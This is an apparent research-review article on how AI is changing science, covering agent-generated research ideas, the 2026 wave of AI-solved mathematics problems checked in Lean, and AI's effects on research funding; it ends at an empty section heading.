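These figures are probably too low, because scientists don't always mention AI in an abstract. When the team examined about 348,000 full articles from the journal *PLOS ONE*, they found AI in 7.6% of them, compared with 2.1% when they examined only the abstracts. *PLOS ONE* publishes a lot of quantitative research, so its rate may be higher than in science generally.

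The fields that use AI most are not always those where its use has grown fastest. The share of works using AI grew 23-fold in dentistry and 20-fold in medicine between 2005 and 2024. It roughly tripled in control and systems engineering, which adopted AI early and still has the second-highest share. Since about 2016, growth has been exponential in almost every field. Mathematics was the clearest exception, at least until 2024.

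Hao and colleagues found that, among the six natural sciences in the *Nature* paper, the share of AI papers grew fastest in biology. It rose 52-fold there between 1980 and 2025, compared with 11-fold in geology. The share of researchers using AI grew fastest in physics, where it rose 362-fold. These multiples are so large partly because few scientists used AI in 1980.

Rich countries publish the most AI research per person, but AI makes up the largest share of national research output in a belt of countries from Indonesia to Algeria. Castro-Torres and colleagues suggest that some poorer countries are concentrating their resources on AI, while research in rich countries still uses more varied methods.

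### Uses of AI that leave no trace

All these counts miss scientists who use AI without saying so in print. Yian Yin, a computational social scientist at Cornell University, praised the scale of the *Nature* study in e-mc2.gr's *AI has supercharged scientists—but may have shrunk science*, but said scientists use so many AI tools, in such different ways, that their effects are extremely hard to quantify. In early 2026 Physics World reported OpenAI's estimate that people were sending ChatGPT nearly 8.4 million messages a week on advanced topics in science and mathematics, almost 50% more than a year earlier.

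Many of those messages will never show up in an abstract. A biologist who asks a chatbot which problem to work on next, then does the experiments by hand, would probably count as someone who doesn't use AI. Yet the chatbot may have influenced the choice of topic more than a program for analysing the results would have.

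## Research ideas chosen by AI agents

Scientists already ask AI for research ideas often enough for its suggestions to affect what they study. Liao and colleagues analysed messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a free ChatGPT plan and found that 68% had sent at least three messages about exploring or refining an idea. According to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, scientists brought a specific question for ChatGPT to work on in about 35% of these messages, asked it to improve an idea they already had in 36%, and asked it to propose the research question in 23%.

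These scientists had signed up for an AI programme, so they probably use AI more than most. Software sorted the messages and nobody read them, which protected the scientists' privacy but left no way to check the sorting by hand. Liao considers it an open question how many AI-generated ideas end up in papers, according to 许's *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (2026). Elisabeth Bik, a research-integrity consultant whom 许 quotes, sees a risk that researchers who get their ideas from AI will crowd onto the same popular topics. Codreanu and colleagues found signs of opposite effects in Google's survey, where scientists reported both a tilt towards safer questions and more insights from other fields.

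### What agents propose from the same starting papers

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, tested what AI proposes when it chooses both the question and the method. They grouped papers that cite the same earlier work to identify 155 research areas, such as pancreatic cancer treatment and offshore wind power, across 12 fields. From each area they drew sets of five related papers published between 2020 and 2025 and gave each set to AI agents, which produced 219,655 usable ideas.

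The agents ran on five frameworks, which are software that sets the steps a language model follows. The simplest asks the model for an idea once. AI Scientist has the model criticise and revise its own ideas, while ResearchAgent plans in stages and scores the results. In Agent Laboratory, several agents with different roles discuss a proposal, and Co-Scientist runs a tournament between competing hypotheses. All but the simplest could search for more papers, but only those already available when the starting papers came out. Tang and Yang combined these frameworks with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and four much smaller models that anyone can download.

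To compare ideas with papers, Tang and Yang used a language model to turn each text into a point in space, much as Hao and colleagues did. They measured how different two texts are by the angle between their points, seen from the origin:

distance = 1 − cos(angle)

The distance is 0 for two texts whose vectors point in the same direction and 1 for two whose vectors are at right angles. The breadth of a research area is the average distance over all pairs of ideas in it, so a single outlying idea has little effect. Tang and Yang compared this breadth with that of the starting papers. For the other measures, they compared the ideas with later human papers that cited at least one of the starting papers.

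| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth within a research area | 0.554 | 0.599 | −7.5% |
| Distance from the centre of the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 | −21% |
| Share of the next year's most common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% | −22% |
| Citation score | 0.387 | 0.492 | −21% |

AI ideas were more alike than human papers for every framework and model, and in every field except mathematics. Some of the difference may come from style, because a handful of models wrote all the AI ideas to similar templates, and texts with similar wording tend to be measured as similar even when their subjects differ.

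The difference in distance is larger, but the set-up probably exaggerates it. The agents had to develop an idea from five papers on one topic, while a human paper counted as follow-on work if it cited even one of them, perhaps for a statistical method it applied to something unrelated. Human authors had also usually read far more than five papers before choosing a question.

The keyword result is harder to interpret. Tang and Yang took the most common 10% of keywords in each field's papers from the following year and counted how many appeared among the AI ideas. AI would score badly on this test if it stuck to old topics, but also if it proposed excellent work on neglected ones. Sticking to old topics seems the more likely explanation, since the ideas also stayed close to their starting papers. Some of the models had probably seen later papers in training, which should have raised their scores.

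The citation result is the weakest of the four. Nobody has cited the AI ideas, so Tang and Yang scored each one by the average citations of the 20 human papers closest to it, adjusted for research area and year. But they scored the human papers by their own citations. When they tested the method on human papers, the neighbours' citations correlated at only 0.155 with a paper's own. The gap also shrinks from 0.105 to between 0.065 and 0.081 when they calculate it separately for each framework.

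Tang and Yang also separated each idea's research question from its methods. Only 10.5% of the ideas asked a question absent from the starting papers, while 90.4% used a new method. The agents almost always kept an existing question in the natural sciences and engineering, but proposed new ones much more often in sociology and business. Much human research also applies new methods to old questions, so 10.5% may not be unusually low. But if scientists followed these suggestions, most would keep working on the same problems with different tools.

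These findings cover only topics within a field, because Tang and Yang chose the field for the agents. The experiment couldn't detect whether agents free to work on anything would favour some disciplines over others.

### Scientists' reactions to AI hypotheses

In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Honglin Bao and colleagues tested AI on problems that scientists had already chosen. They collected 121,640 preprints (papers posted online before peer review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. A language model extracted each paper's central puzzle, background and hypotheses. Bao's team removed any background that revealed the hypotheses, then asked 26 models to propose their own. Authors each rated five of the models' hypotheses for their own paper. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 gave usable ratings.

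Nineteen of the models were ordinary chat models, and their hypotheses were very similar to one another. The other seven were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Bao and colleagues found no significant difference in variety between the reasoning models' hypotheses and the authors' own.

This result is more encouraging than Tang and Yang's, perhaps because the tasks differed. Bao's team supplied the question and asked the models only for answers, while Tang and Yang's agents could also choose the question and mostly kept an old one. AI may be better at producing varied answers than varied questions. Bao's team also measured the variety of answers from several companies' models combined, so scientists who all consult the same model may get less variety.

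Scientists can themselves narrow the range of ideas pursued when they choose among AI's suggestions. In Bao's statistical analysis, a hypothesis's likelihood of being true had about two and a half times as much influence as its novelty on whether a scientist wanted to pursue it. Scientists also favoured hypotheses that resembled their own. The preference for likely hypotheses was strongest in biology and medicine, where a failed experiment can be expensive. Even a varied set of suggestions could therefore lead to conventional research. However, the scientists knew that AI had written the hypotheses, and saying that one would pursue an idea is much easier than pursuing it.

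The models also rarely proposed null hypotheses, which predict that something has no effect. Human authors proposed them in only 0.8% of papers, and every model proposed them even less often. In 90.6% of the cases where human authors proposed a null hypothesis, none of the models did. This could affect how scientists divide their effort, because evidence that a drug or gene has no effect gives other researchers a reason to work on something else.

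Bao's team mapped 39 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025 to look for AI's effects on whole fields. The range of topics in medical research briefly widened, then narrowed after 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. This comes closer to showing that a whole field narrowed than comparing papers with and without AI does. But research on COVID-19 also grew and shrank around that time, and the study can't separate its effect from AI's.

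### Agents that see one another's choices

Groups of agents could narrow their attention further if they copy one another. Chupilkin (2026), in *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, tested this by adapting an experiment on how people choose music. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol saw the titles and abstracts of all 114 regular research articles that the *American Economic Review* published in 2025. Each agent could choose any number of them to read in full.

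Chupilkin ran 1,000 agents one after another, in ten communities of 100. Agents in five communities saw how many earlier agents had chosen each paper, while those in the other five chose independently.

| | Independent | Saw earlier choices |
|---|---|---|
| Papers chosen by the average agent | 17.3 | 14.3 |
| Papers chosen at least once in the average community | 74.8 | 53.4 |
| Papers chosen at least once in any of the five communities | 90 | 73 |
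| Papers that received 80% of a community's choices | 22.6 | 13.2 |

Agents that saw earlier choices picked fewer papers, which alone would reduce the number of different papers covered. Chupilkin therefore compared the communities again after randomly discarding choices until every community had the same number. The choices were as concentrated as in the first comparison.

A further experiment showed that popularity itself changed the agents' choices. In 20 new communities of ten agents, Chupilkin gave randomly selected papers a false head start of five choices. Later agents chose these papers 60% of the time, compared with 14.45% for the same papers in communities where they had no head start. A few chance choices early on could therefore steer a large group of agents towards one topic, even if each agent had read every abstract.

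The independent agents' choices matter just as much for the spread of research, because 500 agents with no information about each other never chose 24 of the 114 papers. Copies of one model make similar choices, so 500 agents don't bring the variety of views that 500 economists would. People also follow popularity, and Chupilkin had no human group for comparison. The agents spent no time or money on reading, used a low reasoning setting and had no research goal. An agent looking for evidence on a particular question might be less influenced by others' choices.

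### What asking for novelty achieves

Tang and Yang's results suggest that asking AI for more varied ideas does little to increase their variety, since every framework they tested already included a request for novelty. Agent Laboratory had the most strongly worded request, for ideas "very innovative and unlike anything seen before". Its ideas moved furthest from the starting papers, nearly as far as later human work (0.382 compared with 0.410), but they were also more like one another than the ideas from any other framework, with a breadth of 0.541.

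The frameworks differ in much more than their wording, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the instruction. That would require running the same agent with and without the instruction. Even when asked for originality, however, these five models were less varied than human authors.

Giving agents more to read seems to help them move further from their starting point. The simplest framework couldn't search for papers, and its ideas stayed closest to the starting point, at a distance of 0.265. Using several models also makes ideas slightly more varied. Ideas from two different models were 0.570 apart on average, compared with about 0.55 for ideas from the same model and 0.599 for human papers.

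Developers could also have an agent generate many ideas and keep the most novel, as some frameworks try to do, but language models are poor judges of novelty. Bao and colleagues tested several automated ways of scoring novelty, and all of them did about as well as chance at identifying which of two hypotheses a scientist had found more novel. One judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave AI-generated hypotheses an average of 6.67 out of 9 for novelty and those written by scientists only 4.36. Telling the judges to use extreme scores barely widened the range of their scores.

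Training worked better than instructions. After Bao's team trained Qwen3-14B, a small model, on the scientists' ratings, it picked the more novel of two biology hypotheses 69% of the time. Independent conference reviewers agree on which of two papers is better about 61% of the time, although that is a somewhat different task. A model like this could help an agent discard conventional ideas, but it would also reproduce scientists' current tastes, including any prejudice against unfamiliar work.

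### Would more capable AI explore further?

Today's AI suggestions may not stay narrow. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) summarises two models by the economist Joshua Gans in which AI fills the gaps between things scientists already know. In these models, AI with limited or moderate power makes research in well-understood areas cheaper, so scientists do more incremental work. They turn to more novel questions only when AI becomes capable enough.

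If AI can answer only questions close to what is already known, scientists get the most help from it by working near existing knowledge. If it can fill in large gaps between known results, a scientist who answers a distant question also learns about the questions in between, which makes distant research worthwhile.

In Gans's models, highly capable AI can encourage scientists to explore so widely that knowledge is spread thin. This can slow growth even though AI also makes research more productive. Modestly capable AI can raise growth when new ideas are getting harder to find.

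Bazzichi and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about the order of events. In their own model, companies innovate by combining two existing ideas. Ideas from distant fields are harder to combine but yield a bigger advance, which earns monopoly profits until a rival's innovation replaces it. A company's research effort R depends on the share of tasks that AI does, α:

R = (mX/α)^α × [l/(1 − α)]^(1 − α)

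Here X is the amount of AI the company uses, m is how productive that AI is, and l is the number of human researchers. AI makes every combination easier, especially distant ones, which encourages companies to be ambitious. But rivals have the same AI, so innovations replace one another faster and each earns profits for less time.

An invented example shows how these two effects can change a company's choice. A small step earns $1 million a year and a big leap earns $3 million. Rivals replace the leap twice as fast, because it gives them more to build on. At a 10% interest rate, an innovation's value is its yearly profit divided by the sum of 0.1 and the number of times a year that rivals replace it.

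| Use of AI | Chance of success: step | Chance of success: leap | Replacements a year: step | Replacements a year: leap | Expected value: step | Expected value: leap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 60% | 15% | 0.05 | 0.1 | $4.0 million | $2.25 million |
| Moderate | 70% | 40% | 0.1 | 0.2 | $3.5 million | $4.0 million |
| Extensive | 90% | 54% | 1 | 2 | $0.82 million | $0.77 million |

With moderate use of AI, the company switches to the leap because the leap has become much more likely to succeed. With extensive use, it goes back to small steps, although leaps have become even easier. Bazzichi and colleagues find this pattern only under certain conditions. As companies become less ambitious, knowledge may keep growing faster because they innovate more often, but its growth can also slow if their ambition falls quickly enough. When each innovation adds less than a certain amount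 to knowledge, companies are less ambitious than would be best for society.

The models differ partly because they treat AI's progress differently. Gans varies how well AI can fill gaps, while Bazzichi and colleagues vary how many tasks it does and focus on competition. Better AI could draw researchers outwards while faster competition pulls them back. That pull may be weaker than Bazzichi and colleagues suggest. Their formula is a geometric mean, which corresponds to a θ of 0 in Jones's terms. If bottlenecks are as strong as Jones thinks, automation will speed up rivals much less than their formula implies. Academic scientists also compete for credit rather than monopoly profits, so the model describes them less well than it does companies.

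The experiments give mixed evidence on whether better models suggest more adventurous ideas. Reasoning made ideas more varied in Bao's study, but in Tang and Yang's, GPT-5.4 had the largest shortfall in breadth of the five models and stayed closest to its starting papers. Llama 3.1, the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), produced the ideas that strayed furthest. Its ideas also did worst on the citation score, where only GPT-5.4's matched human work. A weak model's ideas may stray because it hasn't understood the papers, so distance alone is a poor measure of useful exploration. OpenAI has since released stronger models than GPT-5.4, and these experiments can't show how varied their ideas would be.

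The research ideas that AI agents choose may also depend heavily on what future models learn from. *NOVA* (2026) gives a mathematical account of AI that proposes candidate discoveries, has a checker accept or reject them, and retrains on the accepted ones. Each round makes ideas like the previous successes more likely, so the system can get stuck in a small area. It continues to explore if developers anchor the model to a fixed starting distribution. Human suggestions help most where the model would almost never produce the next valid idea by itself. The loop also needs a checker that rarely makes mistakes, because errors it accepts contaminate later rounds. Mathematicians have such a checker in software that verifies formal proofs.

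## Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is the science least limited by laboratory work, and software can check a finished proof. Jones's model predicts very large gains for such a field, yet mathematicians were slow to adopt AI until 2024. Between May and November 2026, AI systems settled hundreds of open problems, including the most famous one. Mathematicians already have a great deal of new work checking and explaining the results. Any effect on jobs and grants will take longer to appear.

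### How a computer checks a proof

Mathematicians usually check a proof by reading it, and its author leaves out steps that a specialist could fill in. A formal proof includes every step, and Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines it as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A computer generally does the checking because there are so many steps. Formalizing a proof used to be laborious. Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack balls, in 1998, and his team did not finish the formal version until 2014.

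Most mathematicians who write formal proofs use Lean, a programming language in which definitions, theorems and proofs are all code. An example on the Lean website proves that every whole number larger than 1 has a prime factor. The code defines a prime, states the theorem, and splits the proof into two cases. If the number n is prime, it is its own prime factor. If it isn't, some smaller number k larger than 1 divides n. Applying the theorem to k gives a prime that divides k and therefore divides n. Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from the definitions or from earlier theorems, and the numbers keep shrinking so that the argument must end.

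People still have to check that a Lean proof has no gaps and that its code states the right theorem. An author can cover a gap with the word "sorry", which closes any goal, as the programmer Dan Abramov (2025) explains in *The Math Is Haunted*. A loose definition can change the theorem. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the code defined "prime" so loosely that every whole number counted, Lean would accept a one-line proof.

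### Why cheap checking attracts AI

AI systems make many wrong attempts for each correct one, so the cost of a discovery depends heavily on the cost of checking:

cost per correct result = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) / share of attempts that are correct

Suppose an attempt costs $500 and one in ten is correct. The other figures in this table are also invented.

| How someone checks each attempt | Cost of one check | Cost per correct result | The same, if attempts become ten times cheaper |
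|---|---|---|---|
| Software | $50 | $5,500 | $1,000 |
| A specialist reads it | $5,000 | $55,000 | $50,500 |
| A laboratory tests it | $50,000 | $505,000 | $500,500 |

Cheaper AI cuts the cost of a result by 82% when software checks it, but by only 1% when a laboratory does. A company that wants confirmed discoveries therefore gets far more of them from the same computing power in mathematics than in biology. It can also train its next model on the results of the software's checks.

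Machine checking can't fully explain AI's success in mathematics, though, because OpenAI released more than half of its October manuscripts without Lean code. The company hasn't disclosed how its model works. Gary Marcus argues in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (2026) that the model might be a step towards general intelligence, or might just exploit Lean and artificial training data in a field where answers are easy to verify.

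### From ten problems to the Riemann hypothesis

In May 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In August it added ten more results. Finding them would have cost about $2,000 in total at OpenAI's own prices, according to a company statement quoted in the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. By September 21, a newer internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*.

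On October 6 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog.

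One of the October results was a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. The full hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, would mean that the number of primes below x never differs from a standard estimate by much more than the square root of x. The October paper proved a limit of roughly x^(7/8). There are about 280 trillion primes below 10^16. For that count, the October limit allows an error of around 100 trillion, compared with around 100 million under the full hypothesis.

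Six weeks later, on November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude, and it consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. That is probably more than all the Lean people had ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Independent mathematicians ran the proof through several proof checkers the next day, and it passed.

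The Riemann hypothesis is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. In 2026, AI also settled another, about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI released a solution in September. Williams reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, announced a stronger one on the same day as the Riemann proof.

### Who chose the problems

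OpenAI hasn't explained how it chose the roughly 4,000 problems behind the October release. A week before that release, in AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), nine prominent mathematicians asked AI companies to explain how they chose their problems and to say how many problems of similar difficulty their models had failed to solve. AGMAI, an independent advisory group that formed after OpenAI approached some of its members, drew on more than 600 replies from mathematicians. OpenAI published the total number of problems attempted, but it gave the prompts for only ten results.

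AGMAI would have preferred that companies not test advanced problems on private models at all. The Association for Human Mathematics objected in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that anyone may try mathematical problems, including a hated corporation. Both sides have a point. Anyone may work on a problem, but only a few companies could attempt 4,000 of them with a model nobody else had, and OpenAI largely decided which open questions mathematicians discussed that autumn.

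Claude worked on the Riemann hypothesis because of one person's interest. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge had been drawn to it since his student days, and he guided Claude's search from a simpler setting towards the full problem.

Academics regain some of the choice when companies release their models. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI wrote that it was working towards releasing the model behind the October results. The company also says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that it is giving 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best public models.

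### Which branches gained

The October results covered most broad areas of mathematics, and group theory, the study of symmetry, seems to have had the largest share of its open problems solved. The mathematician Xiaolei Wu reported in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that the group theory section included almost all the major open problems in the field. Olle Häggström wrote in *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event* (2026) that he recognised problems he had failed to solve decades before about percolation, the study of how connections form in random networks.

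Nobody outside OpenAI can say which branches of mathematics the model did badly in. If a branch has few results, the model may have failed at its problems or OpenAI may have set few of them. A list of all 4,000 problems would show which is true.

AI was applied to many topics, but mostly to settle questions that someone had already stated precisely. Nicholas Williams, another of the mathematicians in the collection, points out that mathematicians also have to work out what the good conjectures should be. Leech and colleagues found that only 21% of the model's results were counterexamples, which are the easiest kind to check because a single case can disprove a general claim.

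Machine checking is also easier in some branches of mathematics than in others. Mathlib, Lean's main library, defines the function at the centre of the Riemann hypothesis, so the October theorem takes only nine lines to state. In a branch whose basic objects are missing from the library, someone must define them first. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that its set of open problems for testing AI doesn't require Lean, partly because some of the problems are hard to express in Lean. If companies come to rely more on Lean, they may favour the branches that Mathlib covers best.

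The October release is also the clearest case so far of correlated progress. Number theory, topology, group theory and computer science all advanced on the same day because all four relied on the same model. The model also used the same methods in different branches. Roman Sauer found a technique he had developed, which replaces one geometric object with another from a distant subject, in the solutions to two problems that he thought could hardly be further apart.

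Mistakes can spread in the same way. The sign error invalidated three papers. OpenAI's answer to another famous question, whether an algorithm can always determine if an equation has a solution in fractions, depends on two other new results from the release. Nobody had confirmed either result when Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release.

### From proving to checking and explaining

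The average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI. All 372 therefore took the equivalent of about 1,100 hours, not counting failed attempts. Nobody has measured how much time mathematicians are spending on these papers, but if two specialists each spent two weeks on every manuscript, for illustration, reading them all would take about 60 working years. Henry Wilton expects to need months just to check and digest the problems he cares about.

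Some papers are very hard to read. One proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who has worked on the conjecture for much of her career, told her husband, Aaronson, that she couldn't read the paper without AI's help. Alpöge tried to turn the Riemann proof into ordinary mathematical writing and got more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

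Lean removes much, but not all, of the work of looking for errors. In a post on Xena, Buzzard recommends several tests for AI-written Lean code and notes that by mid-November nobody had run them systematically on the October release. In a passage of the post quoted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer (2026), he counted 290 results with Lean code and found that the code for about 38 of them didn't state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove a 1960 conjecture in algebra, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never said otherwise, but a reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that a computer had checked the whole result.

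AI is taking over the writing of formal proofs. Buzzard had been formalising Fermat's Last Theorem when an internal Anthropic model finished first, as he describes in Xena's *FLT* (2026). His project keeps some of its value because it uses a more modern argument than Anthropic's version, which follows one from the 1990s. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Mitchell Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can now check their own papers in Lean. The tools that produce so many proofs may therefore also take over part of the checking.

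Some enthusiasts want AI to formalise all of mathematics immediately. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support the aim but warn that rushing would waste resources at best and would more likely do lasting damage. Specialists would have to help design a library that others can build on, which would take time from their other research.

People also help write up what AI finds. For the August results, they worked with OpenAI's model to turn its arguments into manuscripts, according to the statement Mowshowitz quotes. Many mathematicians will probably do similar work, at least while AI remains better at finding proofs than at explaining them.

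### Students, jobs and grants

The experts in *'Breathtaking', 'devastating'* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Straits Times, expect graduate students to suffer the most. A doctoral student may spend years on a problem that an AI model then solves in an afternoon. Henry Bradford fears that bright young people will no longer have a reason to put in the years of effort needed to contribute to the field.

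Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard in October to discuss how to respond to AI. For decades, departments have hired and promoted people mainly for proving theorems. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends giving much more credit for clear explanations, new questions, and turning AI's proofs into readable mathematics. It also suggests that departments, for now, let job applicants leave out their research plans, presumably because nobody knows which problems will still be open.

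If departments follow this advice, young mathematicians will have a reason to move from proving to explaining. But these are recommendations, and the summit didn't report any change in the number of jobs or grants. Most universities hire and most funders award grants on a yearly cycle, so decisions made since October will take time to show up in statistics.

AI companies may influence funding sooner. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes on major results produced by AI. Mathematics accounts for only about 1% of American universities' research spending, so a small sum for an AI company could matter a great deal to mathematicians. AGMAI calls for companies to pay for this work and for existing nonprofit institutions to distribute the money. Even then, if the money is only for understanding AI's results, a company's choice of problems for its AI will also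 influence what mathematicians work on afterwards.

### Little effect yet on other sciences

Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results when he wrote about them that week. One of the most striking is a faster way to compute the Fourier transform, which engineers use constantly to break signals into frequencies. The old method takes time proportional to n log n for n data points. The new one reduces the power of the logarithm from 1 to about 0.9999999999999, which would save less than a trillionth of the time for a billion points, other things being equal. The weaker Riemann result removes the need for random choices in some tests of whether a number is prime, but this has little practical benefit so far because the random versions are already fast.

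Two months is too short to judge spillovers, which took years to show up in Liu and Ma's patent data. Aaronson expects that mathematicians who understood all the new ideas would find many uses for them, some practical. Axios suggests in *AI is changing math* (2026) that medicine and engineering could benefit, but this is only a hope.

### Easy to check or worth solving?

The events of 2026 support the view that research effort now depends more on how easily results can be checked than on how important they are. Few people would consider a solution to the Unique Games Conjecture more urgent than a treatment for dementia, but AI companies could announce hundreds of mathematical results with little or no laboratory work.

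Ease of checking may have drawn AI to mathematics, but importance may then have guided the choice of problems within it. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's results include 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. AI models ranked the problems, so this is weak evidence, but mathematicians' reactions also suggest that OpenAI chose problems they cared about.

Solving problems also raises new ones. At least one follow-up to the weaker Riemann result appeared within days, and OpenAI says its disproof of Erdős's conjecture has led to further work in mathematics and computer science. Wilton objects that open problems gave mathematicians long-term goals and a measure of progress, and that so many solutions at once leave them no time to prepare. AI may also solve the new problems before anyone can build a career on them.

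The number of new problems the results open will depend partly on whether people, or AI models working with them, can explain the proofs. Mathematicians have proved many theorems on the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and they can now drop that assumption. They will have more trouble borrowing the proof's methods, because nobody has yet written the proof in a form people can read.

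## Public research money: a biomedical funder and the US federal budget

AI companies chose many of the mathematical problems that AI solved in 2026, but governments and large foundations still decide much of what universities study. Their records give clearer evidence that AI is changing how researchers organise projects than that it is moving money among fields. The US government has made AI central to its plans for science, but the biggest changes proposed for the 2027 federal science budget come mostly from general cuts and politics.

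### What AI projects spend their money on

In *Artificial Intelligence in Science: Returns, Reallocation, and Reorganization* (2026), Moh Hosseinioun, Brian Uzzi and Henrik Barslund Fosse studied proposals to a large international funder of biomedical research, including those it turned down. Studies of published papers miss unfunded projects. The researchers combined a keyword search with a language model, which classified whether each project used AI, what type, and for what purpose. A keyword search alone would also have picked up proposals that mention AI only in passing. They then linked the proposals to their budgets, staff and subsequent papers.

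Projects that used AI put more of their resources into people. They had larger teams and took on a wider range of tasks, with most of the growth in developing ideas and running experiments. This fits Jones's model, in which better machines free money for the tasks they can't do. A simpler possible explanation is that an AI project may need a data scientist as well as the usual biologists, and a team that plans more tasks needs more people whatever tools it uses.

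The larger teams seem to conflict with the finding by Hao and colleagues that AI papers have fewer junior authors. Both could be right, because a project's staff may write several papers in smaller groups. Hao and colleagues also included papers dating back to 1980, when AI projects were very different.

AI projects had modestly better scientific results in the short run, and most of the improvement came from the top performers. This could matter to a funder who hopes for a few major discoveries, even if the typical AI project does little better than other projects. But the improvement may have appeared because strong teams took up AI sooner. Hosseinioun and colleagues compare AI to earlier general-purpose technologies, which brought large gains only after people reorganised their work around them. They think productivity may rise later, since language models are getting better at the tasks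 that grew most in AI projects.

All of these changes were within projects. A funder could pay for more people and less equipment in every project without changing any disease's share of the money.

### Where AI money goes at the NIH

The NIH's records show more clearly how AI projects are spread among medical fields. In *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) examined 58,746 projects that the agency funded in fiscal 2025. They used a language model to identify projects in which AI played a substantial part, based on each project's title, abstract and key terms. It identified 9,363, or 15.9% of the total.

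AI projects received 13.4% more funding than other projects. If this is the difference in average funding per project, AI projects got about 18% of the money. The data include only funded projects, so they don't show whether AI proposals were more likely to win funding. The extra funding might just reflect larger teams.

Cancer, ageing and mental health received half of the AI funding, while research on health disparities (differences in health between social groups) received 5.7%. Nananukul and Kejriwal point out that the leading areas have large public datasets, computing platforms and commercial partners. That is a plausible reason for the concentration, but the NIH's institutes for cancer, ageing and mental health are also among its larger ones, so they would receive a lot of AI money even if researchers in every area used AI equally. A better test would compare each area's share of AI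 projects with its share of other projects. Politics may also have affected the result, because the NIH cancelled many grants on health disparities in 2025 under the Trump administration.

Only 14.7% of the AI projects involved using AI in clinics or health programmes, and 79% were still at the research and development stage. A single year of data can't show whether AI has moved money from one disease to another.

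### Proposals written with AI

Researchers also use AI to write proposals, including proposals for research that doesn't involve AI. Yifan Qian, Zhe Wen, Alexander Furnas and colleagues studied this in *The Rise of Large Language Models…* (2026), a paper on how the models affect what US agencies fund. They examined confidential proposals from two large universities to the NIH and to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which supports basic research outside medicine. According to Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals*, the study covered 5,700 proposals and 131,000 public records of awards from 2021 to 2025.

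Proposals with heavier AI use were more similar to work the NIH and NSF had already funded. At the NIH, they were also about four percentage points more likely to win funding, according to Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding* (2026). They had no comparable advantage at the NSF.

An advantage of four percentage points in success rate would not change the NIH's choices much by itself. Suppose 1,000 applicants use AI heavily and have a 24% success rate, while another 1,000 hardly use it and have a 20% success rate. The heavy users would get 240 of the 440 awards, or 55% instead of 50%. The effect on what the agency funds could be much larger if nearly all applicants drafted with AI, because nearly all the proposals reviewers chose from would stay close to earlier awards.

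In Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants, study finds* (2026), Qian said his team could only speculate about why NIH reviewers preferred these proposals. Reviewers may reward safe projects that promise several papers, and AI may help applicants fit that template. The similarity might also be partly in the wording, as it might be for the AI-generated ideas that Tang and Yang measured. Still, the result should worry a public funder whose job includes backing risky research. The result concerns the choice of topics within each agency, whereas the division between medicine and other sciences depends mostly on the agencies' budgets.

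### The Genesis Mission

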